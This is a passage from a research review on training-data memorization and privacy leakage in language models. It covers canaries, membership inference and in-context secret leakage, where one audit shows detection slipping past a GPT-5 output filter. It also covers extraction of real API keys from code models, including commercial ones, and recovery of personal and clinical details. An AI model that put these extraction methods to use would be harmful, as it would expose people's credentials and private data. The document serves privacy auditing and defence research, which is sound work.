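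The best canaries for recovering content were less extreme. Mitchell and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and asked for the next ten, and temperatures of 0.8–1.5 worked best. Recovery here required the correct token to be the model's most probable one at nearly every step, whereas detection needs only a rise in probability. If training raises a phrase's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, that is strong evidence that the phrase was in the data, but the model will still rarely write it.

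#### A more sensitive test of synthetic text

Mitchell and colleagues also revisited the finding that surprising text leaves little trace in a model's writing. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a fresh copy of Gemma on them, and checked whether this copy gave the planted canaries a higher probability than the controls. A canary could slightly affect many emails without any of them resembling it, and these small effects could add up in the copy's weights.

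When each canary appeared ten times, μ was 2.52 for canaries made at T = 3, 1.87 for those made at T = 0.8, 1.45 for real Enron emails and 0.61 for random tokens. Counting word pairs gave only 0.11–0.27 for every type, although this version did not use the comparison models that Meeus and colleagues had used. Surprising text can therefore affect a model's output in ways that counting word pairs does not detect. When each canary appeared three times, μ was higher for canaries made at T = 0.8 (0.70) than for those made at T = 3 (0.26). Surprising canaries thus seem to have an advantage in synthetic text only when they are repeated enough for the model to learn them well.

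The choice of canary can also determine whether a defence appears to work. Mitchell and colleagues trained Gemma 3 1B with a very small amount of differential-privacy noise, for long enough to make it as useful as a normally trained model. Only canaries made by temperature sampling showed leakage (μ) above 1.35, so an audit using any of the other types would have missed leakage at that level.

### Random strings, rare words and false facts in context

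A model does not need to memorize a context secret. *ContextLeak* (Choi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants whose prompts contain worked examples from a private dataset, typically 20 of them. In each trial, there was a 50% chance that a canary replaced one of the examples. An auditor then sent a question and judged from the reply whether the canary was there.

Choi and colleagues compared three kinds of canary: a string of 64 random hexadecimal digits, a series of 16 rare words and word fragments, and a false statement, such as that the sun rises in the west. They tested each on Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1, in one task that required a label and another that required a summary. The hexadecimal strings were detected most consistently, except that Llama did badly with one phrasing of the question.

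One possible reason is that a random string of this length is almost certain to be unique, so a model is unlikely to confuse it with other text. Choi and colleagues warn that a canary already present in a model's pretraining data could cause false alarms, and a familiar false statement seems more likely to cause this problem. But the three types differ in format, length, meaning and plausibility, so the comparison can't show which property mattered.

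Small models often failed the test even though the canary was in their context. Even without protective noise, auditors judged correctly in only 50.2% of trials with Llama-3.1-8B and 61.2% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Choi and colleagues attribute these low scores to the models' weaker ability to follow instructions, so they are poor evidence that small models leak less.

In one defence, GPT-5 inspected each reply and blocked any that contained private examples. This stopped direct requests for the examples from working, but auditors could still detect the canary in every trial. A reply could reveal the canary's presence by giving one harmless label instead of another, with no private text for the filter to find. In most of the tests, the auditor's question also contained the canary, so the auditor learned only that it was present.

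### Detecting a record and recovering its content

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes membership inference as answering a yes-or-no question about whether a text was in the training data, whereas extraction produces the text itself. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how much the two can differ. They trained a 140-million-parameter model in one pass over about 7 million web documents, and used 128 comparison models to judge which documents it had seen. Of the 1,000 documents scored as most likely to have been in the training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by chance.

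They then calculated how likely the model was, given the first 50 tokens of each of those documents, to produce the next 50. For the easiest of the 713, someone would need about 230,000 tries to have a 90% chance of success, or roughly a one in 100,000 chance per try. The attack had correctly identified hundreds of training documents, but none could be recovered in practice. The model was small and was trained on each document once, so larger models or repeated documents could give a different result.

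The synthetic text in *The Canary's Echo* also revealed little content. For hybrid canaries on SST-2, the synthetic records contained an average of 4.9 of a canary's four-word sequences when the canary was in the training data and 4.1 when it was not. Even for the canary that the attack identified most confidently, the longest matching passage was 52 of the canary's 296 characters and came from a repeated image credit.

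Unusual text can be easy to recover in other conditions. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that examples with more rare words were memorized more. Among 260,000 training samples, the one with the rarest words was a Japanese sequence, which the model reproduced in full when given a single token. That token probably occurred in few other places, so it could be enough to identify the sequence.

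*Memory Dial* (2026) reports the opposite, that models recall common sequences more easily than rare ones. It measured recall by how well a model predicted the end of a sequence, but a model can predict common text well without having memorized it. Common sequences had the advantage even before the researchers increased the pressure to memorize. They also gained more from the increase, but this may be because the model saw them more often rather than because they were more plausible.

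Ordinary details can also appear in a model's output by coincidence. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) randomly split each dataset in half, generated synthetic text from one half and searched it for rare details from both. In a finance dataset, 271 of the 763 matches with personal details were "phantoms", meaning they matched people whose records the generator had not used. A phone number can match this way if the generator has learned the local area code and fills in the rest.

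An average membership score can also hide the records most at risk. In tests on open models, *Leak It* (2026) found that a method that did not use the model distinguished training documents from others at least as well as any attack based on the model's output. Yet some documents, concentrated in computer code, could be recovered word for word.

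## API keys and passwords learned from source code

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to show that it has permission to use the service. Providers make keys random so that nobody can guess them, but developers sometimes write keys directly into their programs and publish the code. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that found keys in more than 100,000 repositories (project folders) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Models trained on such code can memorize the keys. A model can also leak a key from a conversation or system prompt, but then it only has to copy the key.

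A language model can memorize random keys, even though they have no grammar or meaning that would help it reproduce them. In *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an open model, OLMo-1B, on a sample of 240,000 passages from its training data. The model reproduced 847 passages perfectly, and the researchers judged 102 of these to be random-looking secrets. They attribute the memorization of these strings to how tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, handle random characters.

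### How a tokenizer divides a key

A random key contains few of the common character combinations that byte-pair encoding merges, and only by chance. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the tokenizer of DeepSeek Coder, a model for writing code, splits the 21-character key jQ68fBxoQcutl5fS1vuY1 into 17 tokens. Fourteen of them are single characters, and the others are "xo", "vu" and the English word "cut". In the line of ordinary code that they use for comparison, 17 tokens cover nearly 60 characters.

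In a test of all 5,776 pairs that can be made from 76 characters common in keys, the tokenizers of DeepSeek Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder tended to keep two lowercase or two uppercase letters together and to split many other pairs, with numerous exceptions. Two models that use a different tokenization method, Unigram, showed similar patterns, so the effect is not limited to byte-pair encoding.

A key's tokens are less evenly distributed than its characters. A GitHub access token, for example, has a fixed four-character prefix followed by 36 random letters and digits. Its entropy is 5.915 bits per character, close to the maximum of 5.977 for the characters it can contain. After tokenization, some single-character tokens are common and most longer ones are rare, so the entropy is lower than it would be if all those tokens were equally common.

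The table shows the results for OLMo-1B's training data.

| Text | Distinct tokens | Bits per token | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-like strings reproduced perfectly | 1,047 | 8.084 | 6.086 |
| Other text reproduced perfectly | 2,897 | 7.329 | 4.966 |
| All text except the labelled keys | 47,945 | 11.175 | 4.744 |

The keys had higher entropy per character than the rest of the sample, but lower entropy per token. Chen and colleagues call this "gibberish bias". Within the keys themselves, entropy was still higher per token than per character.

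Gibberish bias doesn't make a key easier to guess. The entropy figures measure how varied the tokens are across a set of texts and ignore their order. A text that alternates between two tokens therefore has an entropy of 1 bit per token, even though each token can be predicted from the one before it. The random part of a GitHub access token contains about 214 bits of entropy, regardless of how a tokenizer splits it.

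### Does token entropy predict memorization?

The link between token entropy and memorization comes from *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of a paper first posted in 2025. The researchers gave models 100 tokens from a training passage and compared the next 50 tokens the model wrote with the original. The score was the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other, so 0 means perfect reproduction. They excluded passages where the model could have copied much of the answer from the prompt.

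They then grouped passages with the same score, pooled the tokens in each group and calculated the entropy. For OLMo-1B, the results fell close to a straight line:

entropy ≈ 7.07 + 0.083 × score.

Text that the model reproduced perfectly had an entropy of about 7 bits per token, and text that it got almost completely wrong had about 11. This tendency for models to reproduce lower-entropy text more accurately is called the entropy-memorization law. The correlation between entropy and reproduction error was 0.972 for OLMo-1B and above 0.9 for the other main models. It was only about 0.6 for individual passages, and Huang, Yang and colleagues state that their method cannot predict how well a model will memorize a particular passage.

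Chen and colleagues apply the law to keys and conclude that keys should be easier to memorize because they have lower token entropy than most text. One sentence in their introduction describes low token entropy as "reducing chances of memorization", which contradicts their results and conclusion.

The results give this conclusion only limited support. All 102 keys came from passages that the model reproduced perfectly, so there were no unmemorized keys for comparison. Keys made up 12% of those passages, but labelling the whole sample by hand was impractical, so their share of it is unknown. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the model memorized keys more often than other text. Among the perfectly reproduced passages, the keys actually had higher token entropy than the rest.

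The size of the groups also affects the comparison. The keys contained only 1,047 distinct tokens, so their entropy could not have exceeded log₂ 1,047, or about 10.03 bits, even if every token had been equally common. The rest of the sample had nearly 48,000 distinct tokens, so its maximum possible entropy was much higher. Some of the gap between 8.084 and 11.175 may therefore reflect the small number of keys.

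Chen and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers adopt larger vocabularies. They built three tokenizers, with about 39,000, 62,000 and 94,000 tokens, and found that as the vocabulary grew, the entropy of keys relative to other text fell from 75.9% to 74.6%. The change is small, and they did not train models with these tokenizers to see whether memorization increased.

### Random strings under controlled conditions

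In an earlier experiment, strings with higher entropy were easier to memorize. Speicher, Khan and colleagues trained models repeatedly on random strings for *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024). The strings were typically 1,024 letters long, drawn from alphabets of 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26 letters, and each letter was a separate token. At each position, they checked whether the model's most probable next token was correct, given the true text up to that point.

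Learning had two phases. In the guessing phase, the model learned which letters the string contained but not their order. Its accuracy rose to the level of a random guess among those letters, which is 50% for a two-letter alphabet and about 4% for 26 letters. In the memorization phase, the model learned which letter came next at each position. The models fully memorized strings from the larger alphabets first, although their accuracy on these strings had been lower in the guessing phase. Pythia-1B and Phi-2.7B had not fully memorized the strings from the two smallest alphabets after 100 passes through them.

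Speicher and colleagues tested whether the size of the alphabet was responsible by keeping all 26 letters but making "a" much more common in some strings, which lowered their entropy. These strings were again harder to memorize, so entropy seems to matter rather than the number of letters. They conclude that the hardest keys to guess may be the most likely to be memorized.

Language models probably memorize high-entropy strings more easily than low-entropy ones because a few characters are enough to identify a position in them. A 26-letter alphabet has 17,576 possible three-letter sequences, so most of those in a random string of 1,024 letters appear only once, and the model can learn what follows each one. A two-letter alphabet has only eight. Each appears about 128 times in a string of the same length, with different continuations, so the model needs more of the preceding text to predict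 the next letter.

Other results show that this explanation is incomplete. When Speicher and colleagues made short sequences more predictive without changing the overall letter frequencies, the models did not memorize the strings noticeably faster. Álvarez Lucendo's master's thesis, *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, proposes a related account in which the speed of memorization depends on the complexity of the contextual cues a model needs to identify a sequence, not on how much information the sequence contains.

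### Why the two findings differ

Much of the difference probably comes from guessing. The entropy-memorization law counts a correct token the same whether the model remembered it or worked it out. Huang, Yang and colleagues found nearly the same relationship on test questions published too late to be in the training data of OLMo-2, a newer version of the model. The correlation was 0.965 on those questions and 0.945 on text from the training data. The model could not have memorized the questions, but it could continue simple patterns in them, such as a table of zeros. At least part of the law therefore seems to describe how predictable text is.

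In the random-string experiments, too, models did better on low-entropy strings at first. A model may still be in the guessing phase for a passage it has seen only a few times, so a finished model could do better on low-entropy text in a test even if many repetitions would favour high-entropy text. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the random-string group, separates reproducing the details of a training string from learning patterns that also apply to new strings.

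Speicher and colleagues showed a model each string the same number of times and measured how quickly the model learned it. Huang, Yang and colleagues instead tested models after training and grouped passages by the outcome, without controlling how often each had appeared in the training data. Low-entropy groups may include more text repeated across many documents, such as software licences, and repetition would make that text easier to reproduce.

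The result can reverse depending on how entropy is defined. Groups that the models reproduced accurately contained far fewer distinct tokens, which limits their entropy. Huang, Yang and colleagues divided each group's entropy by the maximum possible for its number of distinct tokens. In OLMo-2, groups with a higher ratio, meaning more evenly distributed tokens, were reproduced with fewer errors (the correlation between ratio and errors was −0.906). This is closer to the random-string result, but the data from Chen and colleagues do not fit it well. With the keys excluded, their perfectly reproduced text had a ratio of 0.637, compared with 0.719 for their whole sample.

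Tokenization is a less likely explanation. Speicher and colleagues found the same two phases when they replaced single letters with a random selection of longer tokens, including whole words. But neither study compared different ways of splitting the same string into tokens. A direct test of gibberish bias would be to train two otherwise identical models on the same keys, one with normal tokenization and one with each character as a separate token.

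Chen and colleagues propose splitting keys into characters as a defence, but they have not tested it, and their own figures make the outcome uncertain. Splitting would reduce the keys' entropy from about 8.1 bits per token to 6.1, and the entropy-memorization law, if applied literally, predicts more memorization at lower entropy.

### Real and invented keys

Models that write code often invent keys that look real. Huang, Li and colleagues removed keys from 900 GitHub files and asked six code-completion tools and chatbots to fill the gaps. GitHub Copilot suggested 2,702 strings in the right format, but the researchers could find only 200 of them on GitHub. Of those, 103 had been removed from the files and 97 were other keys.

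Finding a key produced by a model on GitHub is strong evidence that the model memorized it. The random part of a test key from the payment company Stripe had 24 letters and digits, which allow about 10⁴³ possible values, so a model would almost never produce an existing key by chance. The test would be less reliable for passwords that people choose, because a model could guess a common word followed by a year, and the same password might well appear in someone's code. GitHub's search can also miss memorized keys because it does not cover old versions of files.

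*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared 311 real and 311 invented keys written by StarCoder2-15B, an open model for code. A key counted as real if it worked on the service or appeared on GitHub other than as an obvious placeholder. The model was given up to seven lines of the preceding code and, if the key type had one, its fixed prefix.

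For real keys, the model usually gave the first few tokens low probabilities. The probabilities then rose quickly, exceeding 0.9 by the tenth token for the 100 real Google keys. For invented keys, the probabilities stayed scattered between low and high values. This fits the idea that a short stretch of a random key is enough to identify the rest. Every Google key begins with AIza, so that prefix leaves many possible continuations, but after a few more characters the model may have memorized only one.

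As with some planted canaries, the main difficulty is therefore getting the model to produce the start of the key. A test that follows only the most likely beginning can miss a key that the model has memorized almost completely.

Nie and colleagues used these differences to guide a search called DeSec. With 1,200 prompts for each of five open models, DeSec found 1,076 real keys, while an ordinary search that kept several candidates at each step found 845. The number per model ranged from 95 for StableCode-3B to 358 for CodeLlama-13B.

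In one comparison of keys produced by a language model, tokens in real keys often had several characters, while those in invented keys were often single characters. Tokenization may explain this difference. In training text, the tokenizer merges characters wherever its rules allow, and a model recalling a key tends to repeat those tokens. A model inventing a key can choose one character at a time, even where the tokenizer would have merged them. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that keys with longer tokens are easier to memorize. The comparison also includes only real keys that the model produced, so it can't show which keys are hardest to memorize.

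### Tests on commercial models

DeSec needs a model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (September 2026), Zhao, Jiang and colleagues tested an approach that needs only the model's replies. They trained a local model on those replies, searched it for likely keys and filtered out strings that looked invented.

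They first ran a controlled experiment, fine-tuning three open models on code containing 100 keys from each of five providers. The table shows how many keys of each type the models produced when they wrote the most likely continuation, averaged over altered versions of the surrounding code.

| Key type | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 55 | 51 | 59 |
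| DeepSeek | 50 | 37 | 48 |
| OpenRouter | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| Stripe test | 3 | 16 | 56 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The new method raised the average across the five types from 28.0 to 35.0 for DeepSeek-Coder, from 30.0 to 35.0 for Qwen and from 44.2 to 49.4 for LLaMA. The differences between key types remained.

Length may explain some of these differences, because one wrong character makes a key useless. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each character right, it would complete a 35-character key about 70% of the time and a 108-character key about 34% of the time. Google and DeepSeek keys were the quickest to generate and OpenAI keys were the slowest, which suggests that the OpenAI keys were longer. But length can't explain why the number of Stripe keys ranged from 3 to 56 across the three models, since all three had trained on the same keys. The models differ in their tokenizers, pretraining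 and architecture, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these factors.

Zhao and colleagues then tested three commercial or publicly available systems and recovered keys from all of them. Their examples include two DeepSeek keys and one Google key from Qwen3-27B, one DeepSeek key from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two DeepSeek keys from Claude Haiku 4.5. All of these keys also appeared in public code on GitHub. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try them on the providers' services, so some or all may no longer have worked. Because these are selected examples without a count of attempts, they don't give a leakage rate for any system or key type.

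### Prefixes, repetition and nearby names

Real keys differ in more than their random characters. Fixed prefixes, repeated copies and the surrounding code could each affect leakage.

#### Fixed prefixes

A key's prefix indicates its type but is the same for every key of that type, so it may help a model produce a believable key without helping it recall a real one. In one of the DeSec tests, 99.5% of the strings generated for Alibaba keys, which begin with LTAI, passed the checks for format and apparent randomness. But the method recovered relatively few real Alibaba keys from any of the models.

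Google OAuth client IDs, which identify an application to Google's login system, end with a recognizable fixed part, so a model writing from left to right gets no help from it at the start. In one test, only 0.5% of DeSec's attempts at these IDs produced a plausible string, although Nie and colleagues attribute this to the IDs' complex format. None of these experiments compared the same keys with and without their prefixes, so it is unknown how much a prefix helps.

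#### Repetition across repositories

The clearest sign that repetition matters comes from Stripe's test keys, which let developers try out payments without moving real money. Huang, Li and colleagues checked whether some of the less sensitive keys they had extracted still worked, and two did. Both were test keys given as examples in Stripe's documentation, and developers can copy them into their projects. Five of the six tools produced one of them, and four produced the other.

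DeSec recovered more Stripe test keys than any other type, although the researchers had found them in only 569 files in open-source repositories. It recovered few Google OAuth IDs, which they had found in 8,777 files. The number of files containing a type of key is therefore a poor guide to how much that type leaks. The number of copies of each individual key may matter more, but the researchers did not report it.

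In a controlled experiment, Zhao and colleagues used keys from their own private accounts and paired each one with a single piece of code. Stripe keys were among the hardest to recover from two of the three models. This suggests that the earlier results had more to do with widely copied keys than with Stripe's format, although the models and training also differed.

Training on other keys may also make a new one easier to memorize, just as planted number codes, or canaries, became easier to memorize after a model had trained on others. Speicher and colleagues found that Pythia-1B needed 29 passes to learn its first 26-letter random string with 99% accuracy, but only eight after it had learned 15 others. It also partly forgot the earlier strings. However, they trained the model on one string at a time and repeated each string far more often than most keys would be repeated in training.

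#### Nearby names and code

The code around a key often includes the provider's name, a web address or a descriptive variable name. These details can help a model reproduce the key, sometimes even when the prompt doesn't exactly match the original file. Huang, Li and colleagues prompted Copilot with code files from which they had removed the keys. Nearly half of the memorized keys it produced were different from the ones they had removed. The model had apparently associated those keys with a more general context, such as code that uses a certain service.

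Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of context by changing the code around the missing key without changing what the program did. As the changes became larger, the share of real keys among the plausible strings fell from 22.6% to 16.8% for DeepSeek and from 24.0% to 19.3% for Google. The share barely changed for OpenAI, OpenRouter or Stripe.

Variable and function names seemed to affect the leakage of some keys but not others. In one comparison using Qwen2.5-Coder, 28.9% of the plausible DeepSeek keys the model produced were real when researchers made small changes to the code's spacing and line breaks. When they instead renamed up to 30% of the variables and functions, the share was 16.3%. For Google keys, the share was 24.0% with the spacing changes and 18.3% with the renaming. Renaming did not reduce the share for OpenAI keys, which was 2.3% with the spacing changes and 2.6% with the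 renaming.

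## Personal facts learned from biographies and records

Personal facts are easier to guess than API keys. A name can suggest a nationality, which can suggest a birthplace. Tests for leaks of personal data therefore need to separate recall, in which a model reproduces a fact from its training data, from inference, in which it works out a likely answer.

One solution is to invent people, plant details about some of them in the training data, and compare the model's results for those people with its results for the ones left out of the data. *Hubble* did this during pretraining.

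### The Hubble biographies

The eight main *Hubble* models form four matched pairs, one for each combination of size (one or eight billion parameters) and amount of training text (100 or 500 billion tokens). One model in each pair was trained only on ordinary English web text, and the other on the same text with biographies, book passages, test questions and other material added. These additions made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one, and the researchers found no loss of general ability in the models trained on them.

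Each biography followed a template and gave a person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and unique ID, a long string of letters and digits. The researchers drew nationalities and occupations from YAGO, a database of real-world facts, and chose names, birthplaces and universities to suit the nationality. They generated the dates of birth, email addresses and IDs at random.

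The number of times each biography appeared (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256) was also chosen at random. This made the number of copies the only systematic difference, whereas on the real web, people whose details appear more often also differ from others in many ways, such as how famous they are. The biographies with zero copies served as controls.

The researchers then tested whether the models could supply one missing fact, such as a person's university. They varied how much of the biography an attacker already had:

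- all the text before and after the missing fact
- all the text before it
- the person's name and nationality
- the name alone

In some tests, the model chose from 10 candidates (15 for email addresses), and its choice was the one it gave the highest probability. In others, it had to write the fact itself, which was harder.

Attackers with the most information did best. The accuracy of nearly 100% after 16 copies, mentioned earlier, came from the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy was also nearly 100% for real biographical details that the researchers took from European Court of Human Rights judgments and planted in the same way.

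### Email addresses, unique IDs and occupations

Email addresses were recoverable in every format. The researchers made the wrong answers among the 15 candidates closely resemble the right address, so a model could not succeed just by spotting a familiar name. The eight-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens still chose correctly 86% of the time for highly repeated biographies, compared with about 7% for random choice.

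Unique IDs could be recovered only with some kinds of prompt. The models could pick the right ID from a set of candidates and could write it out after reading the rest of the biography, but when given only a name, they wrote a generic statement instead. They had clearly memorized the IDs but failed to retrieve them from the name alone. As with API keys, the difficulty was getting the model to start the string.

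Occupation was the hardest fact to recover in one of the tests. When the attacker had only the name and nationality, the models chose the right occupation less than half the time, even for highly repeated biographies, while their accuracy for other facts was nearly perfect. *Hubble* does not explain this. A model's general expectations about common jobs may outweigh what it has learned about one person. Models have weaker expectations about an email address or random ID.

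How easy a fact is to guess therefore doesn't explain these differences well. A random ID is far harder to guess than an occupation, yet the models could recover it more reliably when they had enough context. Structure may matter, but the template always gave the facts in the same order, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of a fact's type and its position. With only the name and nationality in the prompt, success generally fell for facts later in the biography, probably because the prompt looked less and less like the original text. Email addresses and IDs were exceptions.

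#### Reworded biographies

The researchers also trained models on copies of biographies that another language model had each reworded without changing the facts. When the attacker had all the surrounding text, the larger model chose the missing fact correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on identical copies. But when the attacker had only a name, the model trained on reworded copies did better if the biographies were repeated many times.

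Varied wording may lead a model to associate a fact with the person rather than with a particular sentence. If so, removing exact duplicates from training data would not be enough to protect someone whose details appear on many differently worded pages. However, the effect depended on model size and format, and the one-billion-parameter model trained on reworded biographies could not write out the facts at all.

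#### Facts that a text only implies

Another *Hubble* test planted conversations between a chatbot and users with invented usernames in the training data. Each user had a persona, a short description of their life and tastes, which shaped what they wrote but never appeared in the training data. The models did little better than chance at picking a user's persona from ten options. They did better at picking the username from ten options when given the persona, reaching 34% accuracy for conversations that appeared 64 times. The models had memorized the conversations but could make only limited use of them to match users with personas.

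### Repetition, corpus size and timing

Controlling the number of copies makes it possible to measure the effect of repetition directly. The table shows how well perplexity separated planted biographies from the controls in models trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Copies of each biography | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters, no planted text |
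|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.506 | 0.538 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.557 | 0.652 | 0.499 |
| 16 | 0.696 | 0.897 | 0.519 |
| 64 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.486 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.516 |

A single copy left almost no detectable trace in either model. The larger model reached a similar score to the smaller one with about a quarter as many copies. As with other membership tests, a high score does not mean an attacker could recover a particular fact.

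#### Diluting sensitive text

When the same planted text was mixed into five times as much other text, memorization increased more slowly with repetition on nearly every test. *Hubble* bases its advice to dilute sensitive data on this result.

In the larger dataset, copies of a biography were also further apart, so the model had more time to forget between them. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of relative frequency. Dilution also has limits, since the 86% success rate for email addresses came from a model trained on the larger dataset.

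#### Early and late exposure

Six additional one-billion-parameter models were each trained on 100 billion tokens, with the planted text appearing only during a particular half or quarter of training. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the tests detected no memorization in the finished model. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more of it than a model trained with the same text spread throughout. In versions saved during training, memorization of some highly repeated texts rose as the copies appeared and declined after the last one.

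This seems to conflict with the fine-tuning experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which codes seen late in training were the least memorized when the learning rate followed a cosine curve. The *Hubble* models also used a cosine curve, but their learning rate levelled off at a tenth of its peak instead of falling close to zero. Late examples could therefore still change the weights substantially, which may explain the difference.

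*Hubble* recommends placing sensitive data early in training, but other research suggests this does not fully protect it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that much of the memorization in the Pythia models happens very early, before they develop basic general abilities. *Position* (2026), a paper on why researchers should study the training process, cites evidence that models absorb text most readily about 10–20% of the way through training.

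These findings are compatible if models memorize a lot early in training and later forget much of it. According to *Don't Forget!*, later training tended to work against the memorization of highly repeated sequences, so continued repetition probably helped preserve them. It worked less against the rare sequences that the models retained. Whether a model retains a fact it learned early may therefore depend on what it learns afterwards, which is hard to predict for any one person's data.

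### Recalled and inferred contact details

The *Hubble* models that never saw the biographies could still often give a person's nationality from the name alone, because they had learned from ordinary web text which names are common in which countries. Without these models for comparison, a test could have counted such answers as leaks of memorized data.

A correct guess can still harm the person it concerns. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, defines personal data in a model as any link between a person, a property and a value that someone could recover from the model. He argues that European data protection law can apply even though the model does not store the fact as a document. But the remedy depends on whether the model recalled the fact or guessed it. Deleting someone's biography from the training data could prevent recall, but it would not stop a model from guessing their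 nationality from their name.

#### Real contact details in Pythia

The text around real contact details often contains clues to them. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, checked by hand 483 real email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers in the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. They gave the models up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and counted only exact reproductions.

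The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 19.6% of email addresses, 14.2% of IP addresses, 3.3% of phone numbers without a country code (2 of 61) and 4.9% of phone numbers with the code +1 (4 of 81). The phone results are imprecise because they are based on so few numbers.

Subramani and colleagues did not measure how much of each answer was already in the prompt. The text before an email address may include its owner's name and employer, which make up most of the address, whereas a phone number usually has no such connection with the words around it. Some of the difference between the two types could come from guessing or copying. The models were also about five times as likely to get an area code right as a complete phone number, as one would expect if the surrounding text often indicated the location.

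#### Removing the clues

Luo and colleagues measured these clues. They looked for the longest run of characters that the secret shared with the prompt, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and divided its length by the length of the secret:

overlap = length of longest shared run / length of secret.

If a prompt contains nine consecutive digits of a 12-digit phone number, the overlap is 0.75. For an email address, the overlap is the average of the username's overlap and the domain's overlap, weighted by length. A prompt that contains all of an eight-letter username but none of a twelve-letter domain has an overlap of 8/20, or 0.4.

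The three tested models had trained on mC4, a public collection of multilingual web text. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%) when given the 100 tokens before each item. The table shows the average overlap for this model's successes and failures.

| Type | Overlap when the model succeeded | Overlap when it failed |
|---|---|---|
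| Email addresses | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The drop to near zero mentioned earlier came from counting only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, and it occurred for both types in every language.

They also tried prompts that contained a person's name but not the original text. The largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, including 143 Gmail addresses whose usernames were nearly always close to the person's name. Only three of the 172 were also among the addresses it reproduced from the original text. If the model had memorized them, more should have appeared in both tests. The few phone numbers it recovered this way were all in Russian records where the email address in the prompt contained the number's digits.

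A model that rarely succeeds without clues may still have memorized the information, because the same words can help it both guess and remember. When a web page gives a name just before an email address, the name supplies part of the address but may also trigger recall of the rest. Excluding prompts that overlap heavily with the answer could therefore exclude some genuine recall.

For comparison, Luo and colleagues collected 16,826 records from outside the training set and removed any with email addresses that the models had seen. At the same level of overlap, the largest model recovered details from these records about as often as from its training data, so recall seems to have contributed little to its successes.

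This conclusion may not apply to all models and datasets. Khaderi and colleagues found that models trained on the Enron emails produced real addresses far more often than guessing from nearby names would. This may be because a company's email archive repeats the same people's addresses many times. Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J-6B on the Enron emails, and it reproduced 333 addresses. Overlap was again higher for successes (0.77) than for failures (0.55), but the gap was smaller.

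When the prompt contained a name or the original text, Luo and colleagues generated only the model's most likely continuation, so they could have missed secrets that repeated sampling would reveal. In a separate test, they repeatedly sampled the model's responses to requests for lists of email addresses or phone numbers that named no one, and only a small share of those it produced were genuine. The results show that many apparent leaks have a simpler explanation, but contact details in training data may still leak.

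### Diagnoses in clinical notes

A diagnosis can be easy to guess, because some conditions are common and many are related to age or sex. Counting the characters that a prompt shares with a diagnosis helps little here, because a prompt can make the diagnosis likely without containing any part of its name. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) instead compared patients whose notes were in the training data with similar patients whose notes were not.

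Researchers continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from 192 family practices in the United States. Training made three passes over the notes, which still contained names and other identifying details. Every patient's record included at least one of six sensitive conditions or events: anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), HIV or abortion.

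#### Matched patients

For each condition, the researchers selected four groups of 100 patients, matched by age, sex and number of notes. Two groups had the condition and two did not. In each pair, one group was in the training data and the other was not.

The researchers gave the model some information about a patient and had it write a clinical note. They removed from the prompts any medications that would reveal the condition, and excluded patients if the rest of the prompt mentioned it. GPT-5 judged whether each note attributed the condition to the patient. In a check of 300 notes, a human reviewer disagreed with 19 of GPT-5's 51 positive verdicts, mostly where the only evidence was a symptom. The researchers therefore reviewed all such verdicts by hand and reversed 82% of those about the model's notes.

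If the model had only been predicting conditions from age, sex and similar clues, it should have done equally well for patients inside and outside the training data. Better performance on patients inside it is therefore evidence of memorization. The table gives averages across the six conditions. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation of patients who have the condition from those who do not.

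| Information in the prompt | Score for patients in the training data | Advantage over matched patients outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Public details, such as age and occupation | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| Public details and name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| Public details, name and some medications | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Details of the latest appointment | 0.739 | 0.223 |

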